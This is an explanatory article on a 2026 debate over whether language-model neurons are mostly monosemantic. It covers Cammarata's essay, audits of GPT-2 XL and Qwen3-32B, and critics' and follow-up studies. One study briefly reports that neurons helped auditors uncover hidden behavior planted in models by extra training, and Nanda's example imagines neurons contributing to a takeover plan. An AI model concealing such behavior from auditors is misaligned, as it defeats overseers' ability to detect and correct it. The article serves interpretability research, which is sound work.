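The famous neuron that fires for both cats and cars, 4e:55, is a separate case in a later layer. Cammarata had seen its images hundreds of times before he tried to think of one thing they might share, and he almost immediately settled on a V shape. The neuron also fires for foxes' faces and pool tables, but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell, according to the Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that rounded shapes push its activation the other way.

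These are good tests, because someone who believed in a "cat and car" neuron would not expect a pool table to excite it. The same kind of test had earlier ruled out "sleekness" as the common property. Still, the images the team optimized for this neuron in 2020 also showed furry legs, and a V shape is a less obvious explanation for those.

### Retraining InceptionV1 at different sizes

The last layer of InceptionV1 was a larger obstacle than any single neuron, because early researchers could easily interpret almost none of its neurons. Cammarata blames architectural problems that made the later layers overflow, and weak tools that made the neurons look even harder to interpret. Network designers have since found ways to help deep layers learn. When he used such improvements to train a version of the same size on the same data, he found 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret.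 He calls it the first non-trivial network he feels he mostly understands, and readers can browse its neurons online.

He then trained versions that differed in size by a factor of 300. If networks start to pack unrelated things together when they run out of neurons, the small versions should have done this the most. He reports that their neurons were also legible but covered broader concepts. A small network might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one has separate neurons for particular kinds.

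A variation on the four-feature calculation in Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* shows why a network might behave this way. One neuron again has to serve four equally likely features, A to D. This time A and B predict the same next token, while C and D each predict a different one. If the neuron fires for A and B, the network predicts perfectly half the time and otherwise has to split its probability between two tokens, so the average loss is

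$$\tfrac{1}{2}\ln 2 \approx 0.35.$$

If it fires for A and C, the network has to split its probability between two tokens every time, and the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Training therefore favors grouping related features. In the original calculation, the four features had nothing in common, and an arbitrary pair was better than a single feature. The toy networks in which Elhage and colleagues first demonstrated superposition also mostly stored independent features, so there were no related ones to group. The dispute is therefore partly about the data, and about how often a network with too few neurons can find related features to merge.

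The experiment on size tests the superposition account more directly than reinterpreting one circuit does. Its weakness is that the person who proposed the hypothesis also judged what counted as legible, as had happened with the curve detectors. An image classifier with 1,000 categories may also need far fewer concepts than a language model, and so have less need to mix them, although the smallest of his versions presumably had to mix some.

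### Recursive generalization

Even in good networks, many neurons respond to a surprising range of things. Cammarata attributes most of this to a process he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron comes during training to detect something related to what it already detects, then something related to that. His example is a neuron in a language model that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later the phrase "do it yourself", which "diy" stands for but which doesn't contain "iy". In the finished neuron, the letters and the phrase seem unrelated, and the connection is visible only from the order in which the neuron learned to detect them.

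The idea had appeared in a subsection of the 2021 paper on CLIP's multimodal neurons, which Cammarata co-wrote, but he had not then watched neurons grow during training. He has since retrained InceptionV1 with its original architecture, which still produces messy late layers, and followed the neurons he found hardest to interpret. They too had grown to respond to related things in a way that made sense.

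Some neurons that seem to respond to a mixture of things turn out to have a single meaning that the observer missed. In a passage thezvi quotes, Cammarata describes a neuron in a frontier language model that fired mostly on "pr" but also on base64-encoded web addresses and some Bengali. He thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture, until he decoded the addresses and found words with "pr" in them. The Bengali, once translated, fit the same pattern. He therefore thinks that calling a neuron "polysemantic" is partly a statement about the observer, who may have bad tools or a bad explanation. He still lists superposition as one possible cause, but thinks it accounts for so little that researchers can ignore it.

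Cammarata also used to think of neurons as nouns, such as "car" or "curve", but now thinks of them "more as control flow", in a passage quoted by the newsletter Hyperdimensional. In this view, a neuron mainly controls what passes through to the rest of the network. When he is stuck on a neuron, he asks himself how he would describe it without listing groups of objects.

Recursive generalization is a plausible account, but a long enough chain of associations can connect almost any two things. "Do it yourself" is already two steps from "iy", and someone might find an equally good path between two meanings that training had combined at random. Evidence from saved training snapshots is much harder to invent afterward, because it shows whether the neuron responded to "diy" before "do it yourself". The account would be stronger still if someone could look at a half-trained neuron and predict which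 meaning it would pick up next.

### What the audit of Qwen3-32B counted

Cammarata reports a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a modern open language model. He estimates that about 90% of its "neuron poles" have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and he and his colleagues do not yet understand the remaining 2–4%. They found similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters.

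Poles come from the kind of neuron that most current language models use, called SwiGLU. Such a neuron computes two weighted sums of the residual stream, a gate $g$ and a second sum $u$, and multiplies them:

$$a = \frac{g}{1+e^{-g}}\cdot u.$$

With $g = 3$, the gate is open, and the activation $a$ is about 5.7 if $u$ is 2 and −5.7 if $u$ is −2. With $g = -3$, the gate is nearly closed, and $a$ is within 0.3 of zero for either value of $u$. The neuron adds $a$ times a fixed vector to the stream, so its positive and negative sides push the stream in opposite directions. The two sides can also respond to different things, and an audit of poles judges them separately.

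thezvi objects to many readers' comparison of the 90% with the 1.7% of neurons that Cammarata's OpenAI project had found interpretable in 2023. The figures come from different models, and the 2023 score measured how well GPT-4's explanation of a neuron predicted its activations, while the 2026 audit counts how many jobs a pole has. A neuron with a clear main job can still score low on the 2023 test if the explanation is clumsy or does not predict how strongly the neuron fires. Counting poles also raises the 2026 figure, because a neuron with one job on each side counts as two clean poles instead of one mixed neuron.

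A recheck of the older model, which the Hindustan Times article reports, removes one of these differences.

| Year | Model | What the researchers judged | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-2 XL | How well an explanation predicts the neuron's activations | 1.7% |
| 2026 | GPT-2 XL | Whether a neuron has one main meaning | About 70% |
| 2026 | Qwen3-32B | Whether a neuron pole has one main job | About 90% |

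The second row is based on a random sample of 500 of the model's 307,200 neurons, so sampling error could shift the figure by about four percentage points either way. The model had not changed since 2023, so the rise from 1.7% to 70% must come from better tools and a different definition of success. The table does not separate their effects, and how much the tools improved remains unknown.

The definition also depends on thresholds, as Cammarata explains in a note. He describes a neuron for the *Titanic* that responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines. Suppose 1,000 passages activate such a neuron. Fifty, all about the ship, activate it to more than half its maximum. Another 150, about other voyages and engines, reach between a tenth and a half of the maximum, and the remaining 800 activate it more weakly and are more varied. A rater who looks at everything above half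 the maximum sees one subject, while a rater who looks at the strongest tenth by rank sees 100 passages, only half of them about the ship, and may count two related jobs.

Tools can also make a neuron look less coherent than it is. Some of the *Titanic* neuron's activations that seemed unrelated came just before the word "boat", but the team's tool missed the connection because it looked only at earlier text. In the sets he examined more closely, counting only strong activations, Cammarata estimates that closer to 97% of neurons are not arbitrary mixtures, though those samples were small. He doesn't consider any single score very important and included one because early reviewers felt lost without it.

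### Praise from OpenAI and doubts from interpretability researchers

The most enthusiastic responses came from people at OpenAI. Dean Ball, who works there, wrote that the day might be one of the most important in the history of deep learning, and a colleague who posts as roon thought alignment could now become a "normal science", according to thezvi. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also publicly praised the essay, according to Xataka's *El miedo a la IA nace de nuestra incapacidad para entender*. OpenAI also had a business interest. It held talks with Goodfire about a possible acquisition or partnership, and Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. That interest is a reason to give more weight to the views of researchers who work on the problem themselves, though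 it does not make the praise insincere.

Their responses were cooler. According to a post that thezvi quotes, interpretability researchers including Leo Gao, first author of OpenAI's main papers on sparse autoencoders and weight-sparse models, found the essay merely fine. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing an MIT Technology Review report, includes the sharpest objections. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, now at the Alignment Research Center, had worked with Cammarata on the game-playing agent in 2020. He estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of the best models' internal computation, and thought the essay gave the public an unrealistic picture.

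Neel Nanda called the work interesting but not a significant change to the big picture. According to IBTimes UK, he thinks the essay's definition of a neuron with a single meaning is too loose, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. He also worries about combinations of neurons. In an example from the Hindustan Times article, a neuron for pointed objects might contribute to a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks. GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion pairs of neurons and far more larger groups, so even a perfect label for every neuron would leave most possible interactions unexamined.

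Cammarata accepts that the importance of combinations is an open question and that some readers have taken his claims too far. On the problem of scale, he argues that understanding compounds, as in a crossword, because each neuron a researcher explains narrows down what its neighbors can be doing. He argues that larger models also help because their neurons are narrower and easier to recognize. He therefore thinks mapping a whole network may be easier than searching it for one vague concept such as deception. He calls his final claim, that this approach might be most of what interpretability needs, "highly speculative". Hilton's figure is a fair objection to treating that claim as an established result.

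### Two follow-up studies in November

Goodfire published the promised companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, on November 10. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), including Cammarata, report that the neurons of language models are sparse, can be described briefly and fire predictably. The paper improves on the essay's method in several ways. It sorts a neuron's activations into "modes" according to the circuit that caused each one, whereas the essay relied on whether the examples looked alike. AI agents write the descriptions, which the paper tests in four ways, including whether a description can be used to predict activations and to write new text that makes the neuron fire. The paper also compares neurons with random directions in the same layer. This control is essential because a capable language model may find a theme in almost any set of passages, and Olah's group had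 noticed as early as 2017 that random directions often seem interpretable.

The companion paper comes from the same company and Cammarata co-wrote it, so it is not an independent replication. The closest thing to an independent replication came from Anthropic's Fellows program on November 23. Olah himself does not appear to have replied publicly.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires on a question about a password-cracking tool, which is called John the Ripper, and on one about the Gospels, the fourth of which is attributed to John. In both cases, the neuron makes the model more likely to write "John". The neuron is polysemantic if judged only by its inputs, and an automated description of when it fires doesn't mention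 the name.

A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but these mostly represented concepts related to the fact. This suggests that, at least for facts, the combinations Nanda worried about consist of parts a person would expect.

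These findings support Cammarata on language models, but they are narrower than his claim. Whether a neuron contributes two concepts at once is a separate question from whether it has unrelated meanings on different occasions. Shone and Dunlap also interpret a neuron's output with Anthropic's Jacobian lens, so they could miss a contribution that no single word names.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tested neurons on safety tasks. Single neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples, much as DeepMind had found with sparse autoencoders. Neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did, and they helped an auditor find hidden behavior in models that had received extra training. They also have the practical advantage of needing no training or labels. The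 comparison with classifiers provides little evidence about superposition, however, because a trained classifier can combine many neurons and would probably do better even if each neuron represented exactly one concept.

### What would decide between the two accounts

Part of the superposition hypothesis would still hold even if Cammarata is right about every neuron. GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons all read from and write to a residual stream of 1,600 numbers, so their directions there must overlap. The title of a forum post, *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*, makes the same distinction. The essay's claim is about neurons, so only evidence about neurons can settle it.

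Better percentages alone won't settle the question, because the two sides disagree about what counts as one thing. A blind test would help. A researcher could build fake neurons by combining the strongest examples from two randomly chosen neurons, mix these with real ones, and ask raters to name a single theme for each or say there is none. If raters found themes in the fakes nearly as often as in the real neurons, the 90% would mean very little. If they rejected the fakes and accepted the real ones, arbitrary mixtures would have to be rare. The raters would need to judge weak activations as well as strong ones, because a neuron could respond strongly to one thing and weakly to something else.

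More decisive evidence would be a circuit like the one the car example was supposed to show. A researcher would have to show that a network spreads one feature over several neurons with unrelated main meanings, that a later neuron recovers the feature by combining them, and that removing this combination damages the network's use of the feature. One such circuit in a modern network would prove that superposition among neurons happens. Cammarata claims only that it is too rare to matter, so refuting him would require finding such circuits regularly, for instance by tracing a random sample of neurons. They would most likely be found among the 2–4% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B that nobody yet understands. If such a search kept finding offshoots and missed explanations, and no neurons that recover hidden features, the superposition account's main prediction about neurons would have failed.
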